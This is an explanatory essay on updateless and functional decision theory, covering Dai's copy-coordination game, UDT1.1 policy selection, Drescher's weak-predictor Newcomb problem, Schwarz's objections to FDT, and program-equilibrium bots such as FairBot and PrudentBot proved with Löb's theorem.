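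Neal thinks that the Prisoner's Dilemma and voting both resemble the impersonal version. In his example of the dilemma, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, must each decide whether to cheat the other. Sue's choice may be evidence of what Alice will do, but it is equally good evidence about Mary or any other embezzler of the same type. Nobody has made a prediction about Alice in particular, so Neal recommends defection.

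FDT need not draw the line there. If Alice and Sue both decide by the same short calculation, each has the same reason to cooperate that an exact copy has, even though Mary would decide that way too. If they tend to agree only because they went to similar schools, FDT gives Neal's answer. Neal considers extending FDT in a similar way to his category-based predictor, because her forecasts rest on earlier participants who had their own decision procedures. He finds it "rather extravagant" to imagine all their past choices changing with one's own. That objection is fair for a town full of people who reason in different ways, but it is much weaker for two agents who have good evidence that they are doing the same calculation.

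## Copies that must choose different actions

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies, each copy can cooperate because it knows the other will do the same. That knowledge doesn't help in a game that rewards the copies only if they choose different actions. Wei Dai described such a game in 2010, after noticing that his original version of updateless decision theory seemed unable to solve it.

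Omega tells a person that it has just copied them and numbered the two copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

A person might well solve this by thinking "copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B" and trusting the other copy to think of it too. Dai was asking the harder question of which general rule would lead an agent to such a plan without anyone adding it by hand for this game. Tossing fair coins is not good enough, because the copies would differ only half the time and get $5 each on average, even though their numbers already distinguish them.

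### Choosing one act at a time

The rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which Dai now calls UDT1, chooses an output only for the input the agent has actually received. The input is everything the agent remembers and perceives, so here it includes the copy's number. The rule relies on a subroutine that Dai called "mathematical intuition", which estimates how the world would go if the procedure gave a particular output. Dai left open how such a subroutine should work. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets the rule out formally. With a tie-breaking rule added, UDT1 does the following on input X:

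1. For each possible output Y, estimate M(X, Y, E), the probability that the history of the world will be E if the procedure returns Y on input X.
2. Multiply each probability by the value of that history, U(E), and add up the results to get the expected value of Y.
3. Return the output with the highest expected value. If several tie, return the one that comes first in the alphabet.

Copy 1 runs this on the input "1". To evaluate A, it must estimate what the same procedure returns on the input "2" if it returns A on the input "1". If it thinks the other copy will choose the same option, A leads to two As and B leads to two Bs, so both options are worth nothing. If it thinks the other copy will choose the opposite option, both are worth $10. More generally, let q be the probability that the other copy chooses differently. If Copy 1 has no reason to make q depend on its own choice, both options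 are worth $10 × q, so it breaks the tie alphabetically and chooses A. Copy 2 goes through the same steps on the input "2" and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

UDT1 can also go wrong when one answer is clearly better. In an example from the reference entry *updateless decision theory*, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to its counterfactual twin saying "$10", and thinks its own answer doesn't affect the twin's. Saying "$10" is then worth $10 × p and saying "$20" is worth $20 × (1 − p), so the agent says "$10" whenever p is above two thirds. Its twin has the same belief and also says "$10", which makes the belief true.

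Game theorists know this kind of failure well, as Diffractor (2024) points out in *UDT1.01*, a series of posts about making updateless decisions with limited computing power. One can treat the versions of an agent in different situations as players who all want the same thing. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Even players with identical goals can be stuck in a bad equilibrium, such as both answering "$10". A UDT1 agent considers changing only its own move, so it stays there.

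### Choosing the whole mapping

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, which is the same thing as a policy. On input X:

1. Put X aside and list every mapping f from possible inputs to possible outputs.
2. For each f, estimate M(f, E), the probability that the history of the world will be E if the procedure implements f. Multiply each probability by U(E) and add up the results.
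3. Select the mapping with the highest total. If several tie, select the one that comes first in a fixed order.
4. Look up X in the selected mapping and return that output.

There are four mappings to compare in the copy game, listed here in alphabetical order.

| Output on input "1" | Output on input "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

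The second and third mappings tie. Both copies make the same comparison and select the second, because it comes earlier in the list. Copy 1 looks up "1" and chooses A, while Copy 2 looks up "2" and chooses B, so both get $10. In the coin example, the mapping that outputs "$20" on both inputs is worth more than any other, so the agent gets $20 without needing to break a tie.

UDT1 and UDT1.1 both break ties alphabetically. Under UDT1, each copy breaks ties between its own actions, so both copies choose the same action and fail. Under UDT1.1, each copy breaks ties between plans for both copies, so they choose the same plan, which can assign them different actions. Each copy uses its number only in the last step, to look up its action in the plan. As McAllister notes, the comparison of plans does not depend on any input, so an agent that remembers the result need not repeat it.

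### Whether better beliefs would have been enough

Some disputed that UDT1 needed repair. The argument against UDT1 assumes that a copy's mathematical intuition treats A and B alike, but the formal rule doesn't require this. Suppose copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is likewise certain that copy 1 will choose A. Copy 1 then values A at $10 and B at nothing, while copy 2 values B at $10 and A at nothing. Copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, so they get paid and both beliefs are correct.

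Critics called this cheating, because anyone who can choose an agent's beliefs can make it do anything, including the worst possible action. Mathematical intuition is supposed to be a general method for estimating how programs behave, so its estimates for this game must come from that method, not from knowing which answer wins.

The defence was to derive the agent's beliefs from three conditions that don't mention winning. The agent must be certain what would follow from each output, and it must be right about the output it actually gives. It must also be right about the output it doesn't give, meaning that if someone changed the procedure's output on that one input, the history the agent expected would come about. Checking every case shows that only two sets of beliefs meet all three conditions. One leads the copies to choose A and B, the other leads them to choose B and A, and they get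 paid either way.

This shows that UDT1 does not have to fail at Dai's game, but it is a weak defence of UDT1 as a general rule. Nothing in the game favours one set of beliefs over the other, so an agent certain of either seems to know more than it could have worked out. Its designer could pick one set by alphabetical order, but that only moves the tie-breaking rule from the agent's procedure into its beliefs. An agent with limited time to think might find one input slightly easier to reason about, and a slight preference could be enough to break the tie, but the copies would then be relying on an accident of how they think.

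The conditions also allow bad outcomes in other games. In the coin example, an agent that is certain its twin will say "$10" meets all three conditions. It says "$10" and gets $10, as it expected. If someone changed only its answer on heads to "$20", the two answers would differ and it would get nothing, also as it expected. The conditions select the Nash equilibria of the game between the agent's versions, and they work for the copy game only because both of its pure-strategy equilibria are good. UDT1.1 directly compares "$20 on both" with "$10 on both", which an agent cannot do using only beliefs about a single act.

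### The cost of considering every policy

With m possible actions and n possible observations, UDT1 compares m actions and UDT1.1 compares mⁿ policies. In the copy game, that means 2 actions and 4 policies, but the gap grows quickly. An agent that sees ten coin tosses before choosing between two actions could see any of 1,024 sequences, so it has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits. One more toss doubles the number of sequences and squares the number of policies.

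Dai described UDT1 as a brute-force search only for simplicity and expected a real agent to do something cleverer. *UDT1.01* argues that no cleverer method will work in every environment. For any policy, one can describe a world that rewards an agent for following it in every conceivable situation and punishes any deviation. The results of other policies do not reveal which policy is rewarded. Writing down a typical world whose next observation may depend on the agent's whole policy also takes more numbers than there are policies. UDT1.1 assumes that the agent has all this information before it starts and does not explain where the information came from.

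Diffractor therefore proposes that an agent can still choose its acts separately in worlds that are simple enough, namely those that are "locally affine". In such a world, the probability of each next observation is a constant plus a separate contribution from each of the agent's decision points, which are the situations in which it may have to act. Raising the probability of an action at one decision point then changes the probability of the observation by the same amount, whatever the agent does at the others.

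Counterfactual mugging meets this condition. If Omega predicts perfectly, it pays out on heads with the same probability that the agent would pay on tails, and nothing else the agent does affects that probability.

The influence of one decision point on another is the size of such a contribution. If switching from one action to the other in one situation changes the chance of some observation elsewhere by three percentage points, the influence is 0.03. A table of these numbers, which *UDT1.01* calls an influence measure, replaces the full description of how the world responds to every policy. With two actions, two possible observations at each step and ten steps, the table has about four million entries. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* reduces this to about two thousand numbers by having the agent track only how each later decision affects the value it expects now, not every route the effect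 takes.

Influence measures also help with an old worry that updateless agents will forever follow plans they made when they knew very little. An agent can compare the probability of reaching its present situation with the influence its act there has on the scenario's initial event. If the probability is much larger, the agent should usually choose based on the act's ordinary consequences. In a world where the initial event depends on the agent following one policy in every situation, every decision would have a large influence on that event. Strict local affineness rules out such a world, because if the influences on one event added up to more than 1, some policy would push its probability above 1 or below 0.

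### Where local affineness fails

Even if every observation's probability is affine, the agent's expected payoff may not be. Suppose an agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with probability p, the same probability with which the agent chooses to fight. The expected payoff is

0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

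which is highest at p = 0.25, where it is 0.5625. Whether the agent should fight more often depends on how often it already fights. More fighting helps if p is 0.1 and hurts if p is 0.5.

The same failure occurs in Dai's own game. Let a be the probability that copy 1 chooses A and b the probability that copy 2 does. They choose differently with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab, where the last term depends on both decisions. Choosing A more often helps copy 1 if b is below one half, hurts if b is above it and makes no difference if b is exactly one half, so no single number measures copy 1's influence on the payment. The proposal thus makes updateless choice easier mostly in worlds where the agent's versions do not need to coordinate, but Dai introduced UDT1.1 because they sometimes need to.

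The suggested workaround starts from a guess about the whole policy. At each decision point, the agent works out which action would be slightly better to take more often if the guess were right, and moves the guess in that direction. Like hill climbing, this can stop short of the best policy. In the coin example, an agent that starts out more than two thirds likely to say "$10" on both sides of the coin moves towards "$10". In the copy game, if the guess gives both copies the same chance of choosing A, both chances move to one half and stay there, so the copies do no better than by tossing coins. A guess that treats the two numbers even slightly differently leads to a full solution. It is plausible but unproved that an agent with a very large number of decision points will seldom get stuck.

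The proposal is also unfinished. Diffractor planned ten posts, with a complete algorithm in the eighth, but the series' contents page still listed only five at the end of 2025. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* reports that the method could not yet use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves those probabilities as it runs. Until it can, the method lacks the mathematical intuition that Dai left as an open problem in 2009.

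### What the copies need to share

UDT1.1 works for the copies because they use the same procedure and know that they do. That procedure must include the same tie-breaking rule. Suppose copy 1 lists the mappings alphabetically and copy 2 lists them in reverse. Copy 1 selects "A on 1, B on 2" and chooses A. Copy 2 selects "B on 1, A on 2" and also chooses A. Either mapping would have worked if both copies had selected it, but they get nothing because they chose the same action.

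They also need the same prior beliefs. If copy 2 mistakenly believed that the game rewards matching choices, it would select "A on both" and choose A, as copy 1 does. An agent that has to work out its influence by thinking can have this problem even when nobody makes a mistake, because versions of it that have thought about different things may estimate that influence differently and work against each other. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* suggests that for effects on other branches, an agent should use the beliefs of its latest past version that did not yet know which branch it would be in. For Dai's copies, that version is the person just before the copying, whom both remember being. This seems sensible, though it means ignoring anything a copy has since learned about how its act affects the other.

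The copies do not need each other's observations, because the mapping already covers every input each copy might receive. *UDT1.01* gives the example of an AI and its clones building something underwater, where radio works badly. Each clone can work out the best plan for all of them and do its own part without swimming back to report what it has found.

The copies' shared preferences matter too. Dai considered two agents that are identical except in what they want. If the first plays D and the second plays C, the first gets 5 and the second gets 4. If they swap moves, the first gets 4 and the second gets 5. If they play the same letter, both get nothing. Each agent can compare whole mappings, but each prefers the one in which it plays D and the other plays C. If each plays its part in the mapping it prefers, both play D and get nothing. A common tie-breaking rule no longer helps, because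 neither agent sees a tie. Agents that are not copies would therefore need something more, such as a contract that both have reason to follow.

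## A predictor weaker than the agent it predicts

The computer scientist Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem, called "agent simulates predictor", in which extra computing power hurts the agent even though the agent could leave it unused. The predictor has too little computing power to run the agent's decision procedure, so she relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much it can compute. The agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's whole procedure and learn her forecast before it chooses.

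Suppose the agent follows UDT and the boxes hold the usual prizes. Events then unfold as follows:

1. The agent runs the predictor's procedure and learns her forecast, so it knows whether the opaque box is full.
2. It imagines taking one box and then taking both. The contents of the box stay the same in both cases, because the agent has already derived them and no longer regards them as depending on its choice.
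3. With the contents fixed, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can work through steps 1 to 3 without running the agent, because they depend only on its method and its computing power. She forecasts two boxes and leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent leaves with $1,000, even though it simulated the predictor accurately and she correctly forecast its choice. A similar agent too weak to simulate her would have treated her forecast as depending on its choice, taken one box, and left with $1 million.

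This case falls outside Neal's definition of a Newcomb problem. He lets participants know everything about the set-up except the forecast, and he requires that nothing they know change the probability that the forecast is correct. Once Drescher's agent has run the predictor and learned that she expects two boxes, her forecast is certain to be right if the agent takes both and certain to be wrong if it takes one. A causal theorist can therefore treat this as an ordinary choice between $1,000 and nothing. But the agent worked out the forecast for itself, and the predictor left the box empty because she expected it to do so.

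### Why setting observations aside is not enough

UDT was meant to protect agents from being harmed by what they learn, and it does so in counterfactual mugging. It doesn't here, because the agent calculates the forecast from a description of the problem instead of observing it, and Dai's rules set aside observations but not mathematics. The agent's "mathematical intuition" can run the predictor. If it does, a UDT1.1 agent finds that the opaque box has the same contents under every policy, so it chooses to take both boxes.

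The agent would need to be logically updateless, which means choosing its policy as if some of its own computations had not yet produced a result. The simplest way to do this is to skip the computation. An EDT agent that considered this early enough would choose not to run the predictor, since it would expect to leave with $1,000 if it did and $1,000,000 if it didn't. The same preference for ignorance led an EDT agent to refuse a free genetic test.

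In a harder variant, the agent cannot avoid learning the prediction, because it gets nothing unless it submits a complete record of the predictor's run along with its choice. To win the million, it must know the prediction and still take one box. In the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky defends updatelessness by arguing that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, as long as it reacts to what it learns as its past self would have wanted.

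That is harder to arrange for mathematics than for coin tosses. Before a toss, an agent can list both results and decide what to do about each. It cannot do this for long calculations, because its later self will be better at mathematics and will discover things that the early agent cannot yet describe. So the early agent has to choose a program for its later self to run without fully understanding what the program will do.

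Lack of trust can also cause the problem. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) describes a version for agents that choose by finding proofs. The agent has more processing power, but the predictor reasons from stronger axioms, so she can prove what the agent will do. The agent can find her forecast only by running her. If the agent had the stronger axioms and could prove that the predictor's were sound, it could show that she forecasts one box exactly when it takes one box, and it would take one. Without such a proof, the forecast looks to the agent like a fixed fact unrelated to its decision. It therefore takes both boxes and ends up with less money, though one could argue that this is the right choice for an agent with no grounds for trusting the predictor.

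### Letting an early stage choose the policy

Demski's proposal, policy selection, divides the agent's thinking into two stages. The agent first runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses the rough probabilities it gets to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later, better probabilities and returns an act. With the policy already fixed, the agent then runs the inductor for much longer and gives the results to the policy.

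This works in Drescher's problem if the predictor's computing time falls between those of the two stages. Suppose, for example, that the early stage runs for 1,000 steps, the predictor for 100,000 and the whole agent for 10 million. After 1,000 steps the agent doesn't know the forecast, but it may think there is a 90% chance that the forecast will match whatever policy it chooses. A policy of taking one box is then worth $900,000. Running the predictor and then doing whatever looks best amounts to taking both boxes, which is worth $101,000, so the early stage selects the one-box policy.

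The predictor has enough time to repeat those 1,000 steps and see which policy they produce, so she fills the box. The late stage can simulate her, learn that the box is full and see that taking both boxes would add $1,000. The policy still returns "one box", and the agent gets $1,000,000.

The agent can still use its other 9,999,000 steps. If a difficult calculation determined which box was the opaque one, the policy could use the late stage's answer and ignore only what that stage had learned about the forecast. When there is no predictor, the early stage would usually select the policy of taking whichever act the late stage's probabilities favour. Demski notes that most useful policies are short programs like this one, which leave nearly all the computation to the late stage.

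The best policy also depends on how the predictor's forecast determines the amount she puts in the box. Demski considers a predictor who fills the box if she thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to take one box. The agent then does best by taking one box with a probability just above 95%, which earns it almost $50 more on average than always taking one box. If she instead puts in an amount proportional to how likely she thinks the agent is to take one box, the agent should always do so.

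The table shows how the invented example changes when the early stage has more or less time, while the predictor still has 100,000 steps.

| Length of early stage | What it believes when it chooses | Policy | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 45% chance that the forecast matches the policy | two boxes | $1,000 |
| 1,000 steps | 90% chance that the forecast matches the policy | one box | $1,000,000 |
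| 200,000 steps | it knows the forecast | two boxes | $1,000 |

After only 10 steps, the inductor has hardly improved on its initial guesses. If it puts the chance of a match at 45%, taking one box appears to be worth $450,000 and taking both $551,000, so the agent commits to the wrong policy. After 200,000 steps, the inductor has finished running the predictor before the agent chooses a policy, and the original problem returns. Either mistake costs the agent $999,000.

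Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it contains no rule for setting the length of the early stage. The agent must think long enough to form sensible beliefs, but it must choose before it learns anything it would do better to ignore. His results cover only the long run, as the agent faces ever larger versions of a problem with ever more time, so an agent facing a single predictor cannot use them to decide when to stop thinking and choose.

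### How little the early stage should know

The difficulty is clearest when the coin in counterfactual mugging is a mathematical fact, such as whether some large number is prime. In the discussion of his *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski asks how many shortcuts for recognizing primes the agent may use before it decides whether the bet is worth taking. An agent that uses all of them knows it has lost and refuses to pay, but one that uses none is easy to exploit. For example, if a stranger asks for a dollar and explains that he would have paid $100 if the second prime had been 4, an agent that has deliberately forgotten enough arithmetic might hand over the dollar.

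One participant in that discussion added that an agent too weak to calculate the result is also too weak to prove that the calculation is hard, so it cannot rule out that a little more thought would settle the question. Demski replied that the agent could still guess, from experience or from the assumptions behind modern cryptography, that certain calculations take a long time. This answer seems good enough for an agent that reasons with probabilities instead of proofs.

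Sometimes policy selection works only if the early stage does not even know that the agent exists. Demski imagines a creator who wants an agent that plants flowers but gives it arbitrary goals that make planting undesirable. The creator studies the code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant. The agent would rather plant flowers than never exist, so policy selection gets it to plant, provided that the early stage has not yet worked out that the agent exists. An agent that begins with axioms about itself, or with any sense data, already knows that it exists, and policy selection no longer gives it a reason to plant.

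In the Troll Bridge problem, no early budget works in the long run. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses while exploring, that is, while trying actions at random to learn from them. Crossing deliberately is safe. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then never cross deliberately, so if it crossed, it would have to be exploring, and the bridge would blow up. The agent can therefore show that if the claim "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem implies that the agent can then prove the claim itself, so it avoids a bridge it could have crossed safely. A short early stage only delays this, because Demski's method lets that stage grow as the problems get larger, until it finds the proof. Demski sketched this argument and had not checked it in detail.

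One response is to give up on logical updatelessness. A participant in the discussion of Soto's essay proposed that agents should use the results of all their computations and be updateless only about observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it still pays in counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin. It does badly in Drescher's problem. The participant was willing to accept some such losses and hoped that agents could often avoid them by making commitments in advance. Soto answered that an agent would have to choose those commitments before it had thought much, so it might choose badly. He also doubted that there is a sharp line between computation and observation, since someone who reads the product of two numbers off a calculator has both observed a display and learned some arithmetic.

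This proposal gives up potential winnings in exchange for a clear rule, which is reasonable if predictors like Drescher's are rare. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* keeps the winnings but locks the agent into a policy it chose when it knew little. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to follow without coming into conflict with its earlier self. *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) reports growing doubt about whether anything more general than policy selection is achievable. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents using several versions of UDT would keep their properties over time.

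### Earlier and later in logical time

Scott Garrabrant has used the idea of "logical time" to describe what goes wrong when an agent thinks for too long. Demski (2018), in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, explains the idea with a chess player who considers moving a bishop, imagines the rest of the game, sees that she would lose and makes a different move. The real game is later in logical time than the imagined one because it depends on it, even though nobody played the imagined game. In general, a computation is later than the computations whose results it uses. Demski presents logical time as an informal aid to intuition and does not try to define it precisely.

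To predict something is to try to be later than it in logical time. Two agents that try to predict each other are therefore competing to be later, but being later is not always an advantage. Drescher's agent becomes later than the predictor by running her. Her forecast is then in its logical past, so the agent no longer sees the forecast as something its choice can affect. Policy selection works because the agent settles its policy before the predictor makes her forecast and does the rest of its thinking afterward, in logical time. The predictor can then respond to the policy, and the agent's later thinking can still use everything learned since. In some games, such as Chicken, an agent may want to make its whole decision early.

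This picture also implies a limit on how reliable a weak predictor can be. She can forecast a much stronger agent well if it has settled into a regular pattern, because she can study how similar agents behave in similar problems. But Demski points out that any method short of running the agent's computation has some chance of being wrong. The agent's late stage always adds a little information she did not have.

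Logical time may also help agents cooperate. Before playing a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can consider easier versions of the game, including ones in which both players have had less time to think. Demski suggests treating these versions as earlier rounds, so that the agent can play tit-for-tat, cooperating if the other player cooperated in them. This makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, since repeated games have very many stable outcomes and some consist almost entirely of defection. Both agents would also need to count the rounds in compatible ways. Demski expects the outcome between two agents that use policy selection to change a great deal if their early stages differ in length.

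### Whether a good policy makes a rational act

Even if an agent could find the right moment to choose its policy, following that policy later might not be rational. Wolfgang Schwarz raises this objection to FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and he published his criticisms after the editors rejected the paper.

Schwarz's main example is blackmail. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if it became public, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim knows that nothing similar will ever happen again. Under FDT, the victim should refuse to pay, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer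 avoid it.

FDT gives this advice in fewer cases than the example suggests. Suppose exposure costs the victim $1,000,000, and the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay and a small fraction e of those who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1 and a policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is better only if e is below one in a million. If the blackmailer is that accurate, FDT does tell the rare victim to lose $1,000,000 rather than pay $1, and Schwarz's objection still applies.

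The same objection applies to Drescher's problem. Suppose the agent has run the predictor and found that she expects it to take both boxes. Adopting a policy of taking one box may have been wise, but the opaque box is empty, so following the policy now means leaving with nothing instead of $1,000.

Defenders of FDT reply that their agents end up richer. Schwarz answers that this depends on whom one counts. Among people who are blackmailed, those who pay do better than those who refuse. FDT comes out ahead only if one also counts the people who were never blackmailed because they would have refused. He agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count them, but even then FDT need not win, because somebody might punish agents for using it. Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent with different desires. If it cared about its twin, it would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and if it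 were proud enough, it would defy blackmailers. Schwarz accepts that such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that problem practically never arises.

Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse even on average. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, and he is miserable, while a man who follows CDT stays childless and happy. One of Schwarz's readers objected that if every father in the line had faced this choice, the first would have had no such reason to have children, so the line would never have begun. Schwarz replied that he meant the links between generations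 to be only probable, in which case the story is possible.

The same reader made a more general argument for FDT. If the predictor is perfect, the situations in which FDT agents lose cannot occur, because a predictor who knew that the agent would refuse to pay would never have blackmailed it. These situations can occur with an imperfect predictor, but they are rarer than those in which FDT agents gain. The argument about perfect predictors does not help in Drescher's problem if Demski is right that a weak predictor of a strong agent is always fallible. An agent that reliably takes one box will then sometimes find it empty and have to decide what to do.

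Another defender, who writes as dxu, argued that a person who seems to be facing a blackmailer may exist only in the imagination of a blackmailer working out what the real person would do. On this argument, someone who would refuse to pay is probably imaginary and so loses nothing by refusing. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. His answer is convincing if the blackmailer uses only a rough impression of the victim, but weaker if the blackmailer runs a simulation that is conscious, as in Neal's argument for taking one box. Drescher's predictor has too little computing power to run such a simulation.

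Defenders have a better argument in Drescher's case, based on Demski's distinction between two types of updatelessness. Unlike the agent that pays in counterfactual mugging, the agent that takes one box here is nearly always the one that receives the money. Demski calls such cases "all-upside", because the benefit of being updateless does not depend on the agent's prior beliefs about a gamble. But this argument is about what usually happens, so it does not help an agent that has run the predictor and found the box empty.

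Yudkowsky would reject the demand for such help. He thinks the principle of rational choice was never to do what is best in the situation one happens to be in. Schwarz thinks a decision theory should do well across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. Defenders of FDT count how the agent came to face a problem as part of the result, because the agent's procedure helped bring it about. Comparing winnings cannot settle this, since the two sides disagree about whose winnings to compare. Schwarz says neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

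## Programs that read each other's source code

Agents that can read each other's code have better evidence about what the other will do than a track record or a resemblance, and they can cooperate in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma without being copies. Suppose two people each submit a program to play the game once on their behalf. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then cooperates or defects. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither person could do better by changing only their own program.

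The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one person switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, so the switcher gets at most 1. Tennenholtz showed that in any game, programs of this kind can sustain every combination of average payoffs that the players could produce by choosing independently, provided that no player gets less than the others could hold them to.

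However, CliqueBot is very fragile. *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), an interview with the computer scientist, describes how two such programs will defect if one has an extra space, or if one says "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other says "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would then have to work out in advance which ones to trust.

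Running the opponent's program to see what it does would be more flexible. But if each program begins by running the other, neither ever finishes, because no two agents of equal size can simulate each other. A program can avoid this either by proving what its opponent will do without running it, or by running it in a way that is sure to stop.

### Cooperation by proof

FairBot, the program at the centre of Barasz and colleagues' paper, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so statements in arithmetic can express claims such as "this program cooperates with that one" and "this claim has a proof".

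If Peano arithmetic proves only true things, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that really will cooperate. It is less obvious what two FairBots do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, decides the matter. Write □P for "P has a proof" and ⊢ P for "the system proves P". The theorem is:

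If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

If a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P. The argument uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P is true". Suppose S has a proof. The system can then prove "if S has a proof, then P is true". It can also confirm that S has a proof, so it can prove P. By assumption, if P has a proof, then P is true. So if S has a proof, P is true, which is equivalent to S. The system can therefore prove S, and P follows.

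Now let A stand for "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B for "the second cooperates with the first". Peano arithmetic proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B, because the second FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the first will.
2. □B → A, for the same reason with the roles exchanged.
3. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both claims yields a proof of each.
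5. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 3 and 4.
6. A and B, from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

Since A and B have proofs, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The derivation requires only that each program follow FairBot's rule, so it still works even if their code differs or is written in different programming languages. The pair is also a program equilibrium, because anyone who switches to a program that defects against FairBot gets at most 1.

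This argument does not depend on cooperation being good for the players. FairBot's mirror image cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. It looks more trusting than FairBot, but the same six lines, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that two such programs defect against each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets its mirror image. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about them into an equally long proof of the mirrored claim. The two must therefore act in opposite ways. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and gets 3, while its opponent cooperates and gets 0.

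### Opponents that would cooperate with anyone

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets only 2, although it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 3. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots because they meet both conditions.

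PrudentBot makes its second check in a slightly stronger proof system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must show that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. This holds only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot also has to consider how the opponent treats a third program like DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues show that a program of this type that considers only how the opponent treats it cannot achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot unless it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

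There is a case for exploiting harmless programs. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. In most of them, FairBot ended up living alongside CooperateBot, since both earned the same. But the more CooperateBots a population contains, the more a newly arrived DefectBot can earn by exploiting them. PrudentBot, which was not included in these simulations, would have driven CooperateBot out by exploiting it, leaving a defector with nobody to exploit.

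### Proof searches that have to end

No real program can search through infinitely many proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies a version of FairBot that considers only proofs of up to k characters. Two of these programs cooperate with each other if k is large enough, though one might expect them to search to their limits, find nothing and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and none of them gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first.

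The proof needs a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of length. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a claim that depends on k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Critch shows that:

If ⊢ for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then ⊢ for every k above some threshold, p(k).

Here f(k) is the length of proof that would be enough to make p(k) true. It must be large enough to fit the argument, which includes the number k, written in about log k characters. The argument also includes proofs that other proofs exist, and these may be longer than the originals. So f(k) must eventually exceed any fixed multiple of log k, even after allowing for this expansion. Critch expects the expansion to be roughly proportional in practical systems, in which case f(k) need only grow faster than log k. For two FairBots with the same limit, f(k) is k, which grows far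 faster than log k.

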